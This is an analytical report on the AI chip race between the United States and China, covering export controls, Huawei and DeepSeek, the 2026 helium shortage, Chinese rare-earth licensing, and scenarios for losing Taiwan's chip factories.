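According to Anthropic, leading Chinese laboratories say that a shortage of compute, caused by the controls, is one of the main obstacles to better models. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". These statements deserve some weight because they contradict the Chinese government's claim that the controls are futile. But executives whose models trail American ones also have a reason to blame the controls, and Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, chose which statements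 to quote.

No one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and comparing China before and after 2022 doesn't isolate their effect because much else changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rules. American companies then bought chips on a scale nobody had planned for, which would have increased their lead even if China had been free to buy as many chips as it could afford. Chinese technology companies were also recovering from their own government's crackdown, and China's falling property market was hurting the wider economy. Later the Chinese government put more money into chipmaking, partly in response to the controls.

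Europe offers a rough comparison. The French developer Mistral could buy any chip that Nvidia made, yet the best open-weight models have come from China. Unrestricted access to chips is not enough to reach the frontier, and Chinese companies have come closer to it than European ones despite the controls. The controls may still have had an effect, since China also has more AI researchers and bigger technology companies than France.

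Sudden changes in the rules could provide better evidence, because little else changes in a few weeks. But installed chips keep working, so a cut-off takes months to affect new models. By then, competitors have released their own models, prices have moved and the government may have changed the rules again.

### Huawei, lithography and memory

Huawei's output is small and shrinking relative to Nvidia's. An analysis that Anthropic cites puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Sales data from late 2025 support the 2026 figure, as they work out at 4.5%.

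Huawei can make more chips even as its output falls as a percentage of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold in a year and that percentage halves, Huawei's output still grows by 25%. That is progress for a Chinese company that needs any chips it can get, but much too slow for one trying to keep up with American rivals.

Huawei's chips are also weaker individually. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and expects the gap to reach as much as 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, is still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Feith attributes much of this difference to export controls.

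SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, and that is too long to print the finest features in one pass. Engineers instead print a layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every pass takes time on an expensive machine and adds a chance of error. If a chip needed 30 extra passes and each ruined 1% of the dies, only 74% would survive.

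China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028. ASML's customers reached large-scale production about nine years after it shipped its first EUV machines. China may be quicker, because it knows the method works and can hire engineers with experience of it, but the prototype is unlikely to help Huawei much before the end of the decade.

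A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could be just as serious a problem. Huawei says the Ascend 950PR uses HBM of its own design, so China can make some, but Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that China still couldn't make it at scale. If HBM supply is what limits production, better lithography won't give Huawei more finished chips.

Huawei is less independent than its earlier products may suggest. Its CloudMatrix system used wafers from TSMC and memory from Samsung, according to the AI Futures Project, which expects Huawei's costs to rise if it has to rely on Chinese suppliers for both. This is why it matters that the November rule's changes for chip factories make it harder for a Chinese designer to get chips from TSMC by disguising their purpose.

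### DeepSeek's R1 as a test

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and within a week Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. Investors feared that good models no longer required so many chips. Critics of the export controls concluded that a Chinese company short of chips had learned to do without them.

R1 was built on DeepSeek's V3 model. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the final training run used 2,048 H800 chips and took less than two months. DeepSeek got the famous figure of about $6 million by multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by a rental price of $2 an hour.

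The report also describes the clearest example of an invention caused by the controls. Because the H800's links were slow, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing communication, and arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating. This recovered much of the performance that the US government had tried to take away, making the H800 nearly as useful as the unrestricted H100. But DeepSeek didn't necessarily gain from the restriction, because with H100s its engineers might have needed fewer units for communication and had more left for training.

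Other parts of V3's efficiency are harder to credit to the controls. Its basic design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, came from earlier research, much of it at Google. Every AI company saves money by using less compute, even if it can buy more chips. The shortage may have made DeepSeek work harder on efficiency, but nobody knows how hard it would have worked otherwise.

Supporters of controls answer that DeepSeek succeeded with chips it had bought legally. The H800 was on sale until October 2023 because the first rules restricted only chips with fast links to other chips. R1 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rules were weak. It is much weaker evidence about the stricter rules that followed, because chips stay in use at the frontier for about four years and DeepSeek had owned its H800s for less than two when it trained V3.

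A fair test of the stricter rules is whether DeepSeek and its competitors can stay close to the frontier as their old chips meet less of their needs. So far they have stayed fairly close, but smuggled and rented chips and distillation helped, so their success doesn't show that efficient methods alone were enough.

### Whether the controls help China's chip industry

Critics also argue that the controls give China a reason to build the industry the United States wants to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes how Chinese companies had begun to run strong open-weight models on chips from Huawei and its competitor Cambricon, and to train some models on Chinese chips. It links faster Chinese chip production to the controls and argues that the chip shortage probably encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese companies now share publicly.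 Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes the commercial version of this argument, that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology.

Anthropic replies that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. The "Made in China 2025" programme and China's national chip investment fund both began years before 2022, and SMIC had produced a 7-nanometre chip by the summer of that year. China has since spent enormous sums and still can't make advanced chips in large numbers.

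This answers only part of the criticism. Subsidies can pay for a factory, but they don't create demand for its products. Before the controls, a Chinese AI company had little reason to choose a slower Huawei chip and rewrite its software to run on it. Afterwards it often had no alternative, and Huawei gained customers who would find faults in its chips and help fix them. Those customers may be worth more to Huawei than another subsidy.

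Huang's proposal has a similar weakness, because China's government wants its companies to depend less on American chips whether or not the United States sells them, as its response to the H20 showed. The cloud executive Anthropic quotes also dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. If that is right, China won't stay dependent for long even if it can buy American chips, and withholding them would do little to speed up its independence.

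The two sides also measure success differently. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI, so the right measure is the gap between American and Chinese compute, not how many chips China makes for itself. By this standard, the controls would still be working if Huawei doubled its output every year, as long as American compute grew faster. Someone who cares about world market share would worry much more about Huawei's growth, because a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry would eventually start to export.

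In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Goujon and Reynolds estimate how different policies would change the gap. They compare compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies can rent American chips from American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the United States stops smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdraws permission to sell the H200. The last column converts their 2030 ratios into time, assuming compute doubles every nine months.

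| American policy | Growth of Chinese chip production | American advantage in 2027 | American advantage in 2030 | Months of growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Weak | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 21 |
| Looser | Strong | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 14 |
| Stricter | Weak | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 37 |
| Stricter | Strong | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 21 |

If Chinese chip production grows at the same rate whatever the United States does, the stricter policy makes the American lead 16 months longer with weak growth and seven months longer with strong growth. But if the critics are right that strict controls turn weak growth into strong growth, the choice is between the first row and the last, and the American advantage in 2030 is 5 to 1 under either policy. The United States would then have given up four years of sales without increasing its 2030 advantage, and would face a stronger Chinese chip industry in the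 2030s.

Even then, the stricter policy would give the United States a much larger advantage in 2027. This makes controls more attractive to those, such as Anthropic, who expect AI to start improving itself within a year or two than to those who expect a contest lasting decades. Supporters and critics could therefore agree about everything the controls have done so far and still disagree about whether to tighten them.

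Goujon and Reynolds think the most likely outcome is a muddled course between the two policies, with China continuing to build its own chip industry. They expect American leaders to hesitate to enforce export controls strictly, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation.

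## The helium and rare-earth shocks of 2025 and 2026

Chinese retaliation would probably involve minerals, because China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths and has restricted their export before. In March 2026 the Iran war cut off about a third of the world's supply of helium, an important material for chipmaking. Chip factories kept running, although some experts had feared stoppages. China's export licensing rules for rare earths did more visible damage in 2025, when American manufacturers began shutting down production within about two months. China announced much broader rules that October but suspended them before most had taken effect.

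### What helium does in a chip factory

To form transistors, chipmakers etch away material from the surface of a wafer, which has to stay at a constant temperature throughout. Factories blow helium over the back of the wafer because the gas carries heat away quickly and evenly (Chan, 2026, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*). Helium also cools EUV lithography machines, according to *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (Zafar, 2026).

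Other gases also don't react with the wafer, but a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) estimated that neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium. Helium is itself expensive compared with most gases, so those who still buy it tend to need it. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant quoted in DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026), said that most users who could switch to something cheaper had already done so.

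Helium is also hard to stockpile. Producers separate it from natural gas and ship it as an extremely cold liquid in insulated containers, which hold it for 35 to 48 days before it warms and starts to escape. Companies can store it indefinitely as a gas, but space is scarce. There are only four underground stores, three in Texas and one in Germany, and most liquid storage sites hold no more than a week's production. No helium buyer could easily match the rubber stockpile the United States had when it entered the Second World War, which was more than a year's supply.

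### The forecasts of March 2026

Qatar's state gas company stopped production on 2 March, two days after the war began, because of Iranian drone attacks. The company expected damage from later strikes to take years to repair and to reduce its annual helium exports by 14%. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About 200 special helium containers, worth around $1 million each, were stuck in the region.

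Asian chipmakers looked very exposed. South Korea bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar. According to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026), Taiwan got nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Jong-hwan Lee, a South Korean professor of semiconductor devices, warned that losing even a few materials could destabilise the whole manufacturing process, because each stage depends on the one before.

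Other experts were calmer. Kornbluth expected suppliers to serve chipmakers and hospitals first. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights predicted on 27 March that supply managers would prevent any large effect on chip sales, and he later assessed his own prediction. The table compares the main forecasts with the outcome.

| Forecast in March 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Without helium, chip fabrication would slow or stop (DW) | Chipmakers still had helium, and Marketplace found no known plant closures by early November |
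| The shortage would reach users within a few weeks (Kornbluth) | Prices rose and at least one supplier rationed a chipmaker |
| Qatar was very unlikely to resume production within six weeks (Kornbluth) | About 30% of world supply was still cut off in November |
| Chip factories would pay more to secure helium (Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University) | GlobalFoundries expected slightly lower profits |
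| The shortage would have little effect on chip sales (Hutcheson) | No measurable effect after ten weeks |

DW's warning may still be right, since nobody has run an advanced chip factory without helium. But losing a third of the world's helium supply would not necessarily cut chip factories' supply by a third.

### What happened to chip production

*The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production ten weeks into the disruption. TSMC told investors that it expected no near-term effect on its operations. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, had secured extra supplies and expected the cost to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point, or $5 million per $1 billion of sales, in each remaining quarter of 2026.

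Ten weeks was a fairly easy test, because helium that had left Qatar before the war kept arriving for the first few weeks, and Lee thought Samsung and SK Hynix probably had several months' supply. Companies also have a reason to reassure their investors.

Later shipments are therefore better evidence. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026. If factories made the dies about 16 weeks before the chips shipped, they made these dies between mid-March and early June, when Qatar's helium was already missing. Bernstein estimated that Samsung and SK Hynix together sold about $16 billion of HBM in the third quarter, although higher prices can raise revenue without more output.

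These figures don't prove that chipmakers lost nothing, because output might have grown faster with plenty of helium. But a small loss would hardly matter to the AI race. If the world's stock of compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, making 2% fewer AI chips for a year would put it about five days behind schedule.

The shortage continued into the summer. In June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, named helium as an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, announced it would raise helium prices by more than 30% on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). At the end of July, *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026) still reported a threat to the most advanced factories.

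By November, Polar Semiconductor, a small chipmaker in Minnesota, was getting restricted deliveries from one of its three helium suppliers. Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor, told Marketplace she hadn't heard of any company closing a plant. She doesn't work for a chipmaker and might not know about a minor slowdown, but a long stoppage at TSMC or Samsung would have been international news.

### How chipmakers replaced the missing helium

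TSMC had reduced its need for new helium before the war. Hutcheson reports that it recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, so it buys only the other 10–20%. If 88% of those purchases came from Qatar, the same as Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, losing them would have left TSMC short of 9–18% of the helium it used, compared with 88% if it recovered none. TSMC also had large stocks and contracts with several suppliers, so its real shortage was probably smaller.

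Other chipmakers had less protection. DW reports that helium recycling is still at an early stage and that manufacturers had already made many of the easy savings after earlier shortages. Samsung had a recycling system but was still expanding it. Intel and Micron had much less to replace, though, because they relied mostly on American helium.

Stored helium gave Asian buyers time to change suppliers. By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to customs data reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). This was partly a return to an older pattern, since the United States and Canada supplied three-quarters of the world's helium in 2010 but 46% by 2025.

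American producers could not replace all of Qatar's output within months, so some users had to manage with less. If chipmakers used a quarter of the world's helium, for example, and kept all of it after a third of world supply disappeared, everyone else would have to give up 44% of theirs. Party balloons are easy to give up, but hospitals need helium to cool the magnets in MRI scanners. Chipmakers could outbid many other users because helium is a very small part of the cost of a chip.

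Governments made this reallocation harder by limiting helium exports. Russia restricted them in April, and China banned them on 10 July. China imports more than 85% of its helium, according to Trivium China's *China bans helium exports to protect domestic supply* (2026), so the ban could do little to hurt rivals but was a reasonable way to keep scarce gas in the country. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, 2026) cited domestic supply as the reason and promised to adjust the policy as conditions changed.

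The helium shock therefore affected both sides of the AI race. China was short of imported helium, and the American side depended on Taiwanese and Korean factories that had lost their main supplier. Those factories now rely more on American helium, which gives the United States a possible chokepoint of its own. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) identifies the drawback. An accident at a large American plant could now disrupt their supply, as the closure of Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas complex, did in March.

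Before the war, the US government had been reducing its protection against a helium shortage. It sold its helium stockpile to the gas company Messer in 2024, and the US Geological Survey had dropped helium from its list of critical minerals because it considered American supply secure. On 23 October 2026 the Energy Department declared helium a critical material, which makes more federal finance available to producers, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026).

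### China's rare-earth licences of April 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemical properties. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, let powerful magnets keep their strength when they get hot. China accounts for roughly 70% of rare-earth mining, 90% of processing and 93% of magnet manufacturing, according to CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025). A magnet maker has limited use for ore from California or Australia if only Chinese companies can refine it in quantity.

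On 4 April 2025, China retaliated against President Trump's new tariffs by restricting exports of seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Exporters could still sell them with a licence, so officials could cause a shortage by processing applications slowly.

The two countries agreed a 90-day tariff truce in Switzerland in May, which was supposed to restore American access to rare earths. China kept delaying licences, and American manufacturers soon began to stop production for lack of materials. The governments reached another agreement in London on 11 June. The episode tested a rare-earth cut-off in practice, and it disrupted American manufacturing within about two months. However, CSIS describes stoppages in manufacturing generally, which do not show that chip production fell.

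Even a partial cut-off can outlast the agreement meant to end it. In January 2026 the data company S&P Global quoted Andrew David of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, as saying that exports of some controlled metals and compounds were still below historical levels and went to fewer countries than before.

Rare-earth buyers had far fewer alternatives than helium buyers, because China had about 90% of rare-earth processing while Qatar had a third of helium production. China also decided which customers got licences. Chipmakers could get scarce helium first by paying more, but offering more for rare earths didn't help a buyer who had been refused a licence.

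### How chipmakers use these materials

Chipmaking uses rare earths mainly in its machines. Lithography machines use motors with strong permanent magnets to move wafers precisely, and many vacuum pumps also contain magnets. Equipment makers coat the inner walls of etching chambers with yttrium oxide to protect them from plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas that etches the wafers.

Some chipmakers also use rare earths in sputtering, which coats a wafer with a very thin layer of material. The machine fires charged atoms at a block of that material, called a target, knocking off atoms that settle on the wafer. The main metal layers in an AI processor come from targets made of copper, tantalum and similar metals, while rare-earth targets are more useful for specialized devices such as magnetic memory and radio filters.

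Shortages would affect these uses at different speeds. A magnet already inside a machine works for years, so a magnet shortage would first delay new machines and repairs. Factories have to replace targets and chamber coatings regularly because they wear out. If China refused licences for all of these uses, a factory could probably continue for a while on existing equipment and stocks, but would find it much harder to expand.

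Gallium and germanium, two metals that China restricts separately, mostly go into other kinds of chips. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) lists the supply chains under pressure as optics, gallium nitride and gallium arsenide. Manufacturers use these two compounds in power electronics, radio chips and lasers. AI data centres need power electronics to convert electricity and lasers to send data through optical cables, so losing these parts could delay a data centre that already had its processors.

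### The rules of October 2025

On 9 October 2025 China announced six more sets of controls. The broadest was *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which extended Chinese licensing to goods that foreign companies made outside China. It used the same legal idea as the American rules that stop TSMC from making certain chips for Chinese customers.

A foreign company would need Chinese permission to export a listed product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. The listed products were certain magnets, sputtering targets, and parts containing those magnets. A $50 magnet would need a licence if it contained five cents' worth of the controlled rare earths, while a $400,000 AI server would reach the threshold only if it contained $400 worth. Foreign factories would also need a licence for listed items they made with Chinese rare-earth technology, such as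 a method for refining metals or making magnets.

MOFCOM planned to decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, which include all the leading AI processors. The same policy applied to memory chips with at least 256 layers, to the equipment and materials for making either kind of chip, and to AI research with potential military uses. The 256-layer limit covers flash memory, which stores data, but not HBM, whose stacks have far fewer layers. MOFCOM would in principle refuse permission for exports to military customers.

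Case-by-case review would have given China more influence than an automatic ban. Officials could approve a magnet for one chip-equipment maker and delay the same magnet for another, or demand detailed information about the buyer's plans. The law firm Mayer Brown expected little disruption if China granted licences widely and promptly (*PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials*, 2025).

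The controls on goods from China itself began on 9 October, and those on foreign-made goods were due to begin on 1 December. China suspended the whole notice on 7 November, so nobody found out how it would have treated advanced chips.

### Which minerals the two pauses cover

China has paused two packages, with different end dates for each pause, and news reports often confuse them. The first is the October package of six notices. MOFCOM and China's customs agency suspended all six from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026 in *商务部、海关总署公告 2025 年第 70 号* (2025). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

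The second package dates from 2024 and applies only to exports to the United States. China paused its ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and its stricter checks on graphite, until 27 November 2026. It then extended the pause until 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026).

| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
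|---|---|---|
| April 2025 licences | Seven rare earths and related products | In force, never paused |
| October 2025, notices 55–58 | Superhard materials, rare-earth equipment and ores, five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), and lithium-battery and graphite products | Paused until 10 January 2027, one day before taking effect in 2025 |
| October 2025, notice 61 | Foreign-made magnets, sputtering targets and related parts, and listed Chinese rare-earth products | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
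| October 2025, notice 62 | Technology for mining, refining and recycling rare earths and making magnets | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| 2024 notice, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials and graphite for the United States | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| 2024 notice, first clause | All dual-use goods (with both civilian and military uses) for American military users | In force, never paused |

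If the pauses end in January, China won't automatically stop all exports. Pitts (2026) made this point about the earlier November deadline, when the likely alternative to an extension was a return to broader licensing. Rare-earth supply would again depend largely on how many licences China issued and how quickly. Gallium, germanium and antimony would be harder to get, because China would go back to refusing most exports of them to the United States.

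The truce also did not prevent new restrictions on individual companies. On 22 June 2026, China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American firms, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to S&P Global's *China's tougher rare earths rules put pressure on supply* (2026). A month later, it imposed the same ban on 14 European companies, according to S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026).

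### What China gained from the threat

China's October rules came ten days after the United States issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. China complained that the Affiliates Rule affected thousands of businesses. Trump responded to the Chinese rules by threatening an extra 100% tariff. CSIS judged that China was probably trying to strengthen its position before Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea later that month.

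That judgement looks right. After the meeting, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and China paused its own controls (Jones Day, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls*, 2025). China obtained a concession without carrying out most of its threat, which was more believable because China had caused shortages that spring. But the United States was also threatening tariffs, so minerals may explain only part of the agreement.

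The United States restricted Chinese access to rented chips in November 2026 despite the threat, a week after China had extended the first pause. China still extended the second pause. Commerce Ministry researcher Zhou Mi called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China may also have wanted to save the threat for a larger dispute. Extending the pauses by two months instead of a year keeps new controls a near-term possibility while the two governments negotiate.

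Each use of the threat gives other countries more reason to build their own supply. In July 2025 the US Defense Department invested $400 million in MP Materials and guaranteed it a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth ingredient in magnets. Without that guarantee, Chinese overproduction could make a new American plant unprofitable. Analysts quoted by S&P Global still expected shortages of heavy rare earths outside China in 2026 and 2027, while companies built new plants.

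China's leverage will therefore probably be greatest in the next year or two. The AI Futures Project expected 2027 and 2028 to be the crucial years of the AI race, and if that is right, new rare-earth plants may come too late to protect the United States. But a magnet shortage would mostly slow the expansion of chip production, so China would have to keep up the cut-off for a long time to erase the American lead in compute. The United States could retaliate throughout that time.

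### Losing a gas and losing a factory

Helium was cheap relative to the chips it helped make, several countries produced it, and two-thirds of world supply remained. Buyers could replace Qatari helium with American helium without redesigning anything. These conditions explain most of the good outcome, and none of them holds for TSMC's most advanced factories. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and moving a design to Samsung or Intel takes years.

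The forecasters who stayed calm about the helium shortage therefore haven't shown that they would be right to stay calm about Taiwan. Recycling reduced TSMC's need for new helium, but recycling chips already sold couldn't replace a lost factory's output. Chipmakers could also outbid buyers who needed helium less. If TSMC's factories stopped, phone makers and AI companies would lose their supply at the same time, and they could buy very few replacements at any price.

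## What losing Taiwan's chip factories would do

Losing Taiwan's chip factories would reduce the supply of AI chips more than any other single shock, but it probably wouldn't give China the lead within a year or two. American companies would keep their existing compute, which is about eight times what Chinese companies have, and Chinese companies would lose Taiwanese chips too. The loss could still decide a close race between one American project and one Chinese one. Taiwan's factories have never been lost, so the evidence consists of scenarios, war games and models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions.

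Most analysts don't expect a war soon. Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled five scenarios for the next five years and considers rising tension without a major crisis the most likely. It gives a low probability to both an invasion and a full blockade. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, notes that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of an invasion within ten years.

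### Blockade, destruction and capture

A blockade would leave the factories standing but stop chips from getting out and supplies from getting in. China might begin with a milder-looking step, such as having a new customs authority inspect every ship. Chips are light enough to leave by air, so China would also have to control flights. Bloomberg Economics expects China to make planes declare their cargo or land in China for inspection. Stocks of chips around the world would run out within weeks.

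Electricity would be another problem, because chip factories can't run without it and Taiwan depends heavily on imported energy. CSIS's *Report Launch* describes a war game that tracked how many ships reached Taiwan and how much power it could generate, as players made new decisions every week for 20 weeks. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), the project included 21 games, in scenarios ranging from a blockade by Chinese non-military forces to a general war. FDD (2025), a think tank, ran a similar exercise, also focused on energy, with teams for China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and other countries.

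The factories could recover from a short blockade. Bloomberg Economics estimates that exports might take months to restart if the factories had been idle. It models a year-long blockade but expects a real one to end much sooner. The German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan* includes a scenario in which the conflict lasts several weeks and American warships escort merchant ships through the blockade. If a three-month blockade and a three-month restart deprived the world of six months of new AI chips, the world would end that period with about 63% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

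The factories might not survive an invasion. Taiwan is so crowded that many military targets are close to its industry, and cyberattacks could cut off power and water even if every missile missed the factories. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged in 2021 that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage equipment that takes months or years to repair or replace, according to Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy. Defense Priorities also cites a 2021 industry estimate that replacing Taiwan's foundries elsewhere would take at least three years and cost $350 billion. The cost is probably higher now.

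Taiwan or its allies might also wreck the factories on purpose. The Conversation's *The microchip industry would implode if China invaded Taiwan* quotes American congressman Seth Moulton's quip, "We're going to blow up TSMC". Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that such a threat would stop an invasion, because China cares much more about Taiwan than about its chips. Demolition could also damage Taiwanese morale. Yadav and Reason find sabotage of key equipment more plausible, such as damage to photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern. Taiwan could instead evacuate its most important engineers, but it would have to know in advance which ones were irreplaceable.

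### Why captured factories would soon stop

Even if China captured the factories undamaged, it would need a steady supply of foreign materials to run them. Chip production can involve more than 1,000 steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Japanese firms such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are important makers of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. A missing photoresist can stop a production line even if every other material arrives. The Japanese firms Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major suppliers of silicon wafers, and Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products supply very pure gases.

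The machines also need parts and expert care. Yadav and Reason doubt that ASML's lithography machines would work properly for even a day without someone managing them. Other essential equipment comes from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Defense Priorities cites an industry count of at least 50 bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, most of them in the United States or allied countries. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) quotes Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, as saying that "nobody can control TSMC by force."

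China would still gain something. It could finish some of the wafers already on the production lines while chemical stocks lasted. Yadav and Reason write that TSMC owns half of all ASML's machines, and Chinese engineers could finally take an EUV machine apart.

The bigger doubt is whether an embargo would last. Yadav and Reason think countries would probably impose sanctions after an invasion but doubt they could maintain them, because the sanctions would hurt everyone. Japan, for example, might resume selling photoresists to China in return for chips for its carmakers. China would then decide which foreign companies got Taiwanese chips, much as it already decides who gets its rare earths.

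### How much other factories could make

Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. This is lower than the roughly 90% usually cited for TSMC, probably because Bloomberg's estimate includes capacity that Intel and Samsung use for their own products.

Moving a chip design to Samsung or Intel takes years, so most AI chip designers could not quickly switch to the remaining 38% of capacity. Tesla would be in a much better position than Nvidia because it already uses both TSMC and Samsung. The remaining capacity would be plenty for AI if designs could move freely, since the four biggest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, although AI's share of advanced production has grown since then.

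TSMC's Arizona factory already makes 4-nanometre chips, including some for Nvidia, but sends them to Taiwan for packaging, without which they can't be used. During a blockade, unpackaged chips could pile up in Arizona. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030 (*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, 2025). Even if AI chips were packaged in America, they would need memory from South Korea, and a war could disrupt Korean ports.

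Money is no longer the main obstacle to building chip factories in the United States. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* (Messingschlager, 2026) describes a January 2026 agreement that combined $250 billion of Taiwanese investment with $250 billion in credit guarantees. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) cites plans for ten TSMC plants in the United States. President Trump expects the country to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations warns in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that the new factories may come too late for the decisive stage of the AI race, partly because labour and water are scarce.

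According to Stratechery, fear of China probably won't solve the problem, because companies rarely pay to insure against a war that may never come. It argues that the revenue they lose to the chip shortage is more likely to push them towards Samsung and Intel. An interruption in 2027 would come before most of these efforts had produced anything.

### How quickly a lead in compute would shrink

If each side's compute normally doubles every nine months, a country that receives no new chips for a year ends it with about 40% of the compute it had planned. This assumes that installed chips keep running and that neither side has spare chips in storage or can take the other's. How much the American lead could shrink depends on what happens to the rival's deliveries.

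| Deliveries of new chips | A 10 to 1 lead after one year | Months until a 10 to 1 lead is gone | Months until a 2 to 1 lead is gone | Months until a 1.5 to 1 lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader gets none, follower still doubles every 9 months | 4 to 1 | 30 | 9 | 5 |
| Leader gets a tenth of what it planned, follower still doubles every 9 months | 4.6 to 1 | Never | 11 | 6 |
| Leader gets none, follower doubles every 18 months | 6.3 to 1 | 60 | 18 | 11 |
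| Neither side gets any | 10 to 1 | Never | Never | Never |

The second row shows why factories outside Taiwan matter so much. A country with a tenfold lead had planned to buy ten times as many chips as its rival, so a tenth of its planned deliveries would equal all of its rival's. Its lead would shrink to about 1.9 to 1 after 30 months, but the rival would never quite catch up.

China would probably grow more slowly than the first row assumes, because many of its chips also come from Taiwan, through legal sales, smuggling or rental. If American companies have about 16 million B300 equivalents, they would normally add about 24 million in the next year. *Voltcraft* estimates that the American side makes 20 times as much compute as China, so Chinese factories would add about 1.2 million to China's 2 million, which is close to doubling every 18 months. If the Americans received no new chips,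 their lead would fall from 8 times China's compute to about 5 times within a year.

If China makes 1–2% as much compute, the lower estimate from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it would add less than half a million, and the American lead would still be more than 6 to 1 after a year. In a war, the United States would probably also cut off the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which could immediately raise the ratio to 12 to 1. China might respond by attacking American data centres, in which case the calculation would no longer apply.

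A single American project could lose its lead over a single Chinese one much sooner. OpenAI would have only about 1.4 times as much compute as a Chinese national project that combined two-thirds of the country's chips. If American chip deliveries stopped while the Chinese project kept doubling its compute every nine months, a lead of 1.5 to 1 would be gone in about five months and a lead of 2 to 1 in nine. If the Chinese project's compute doubled every 18 months instead, closing those gaps would take about 11 and 18 months.

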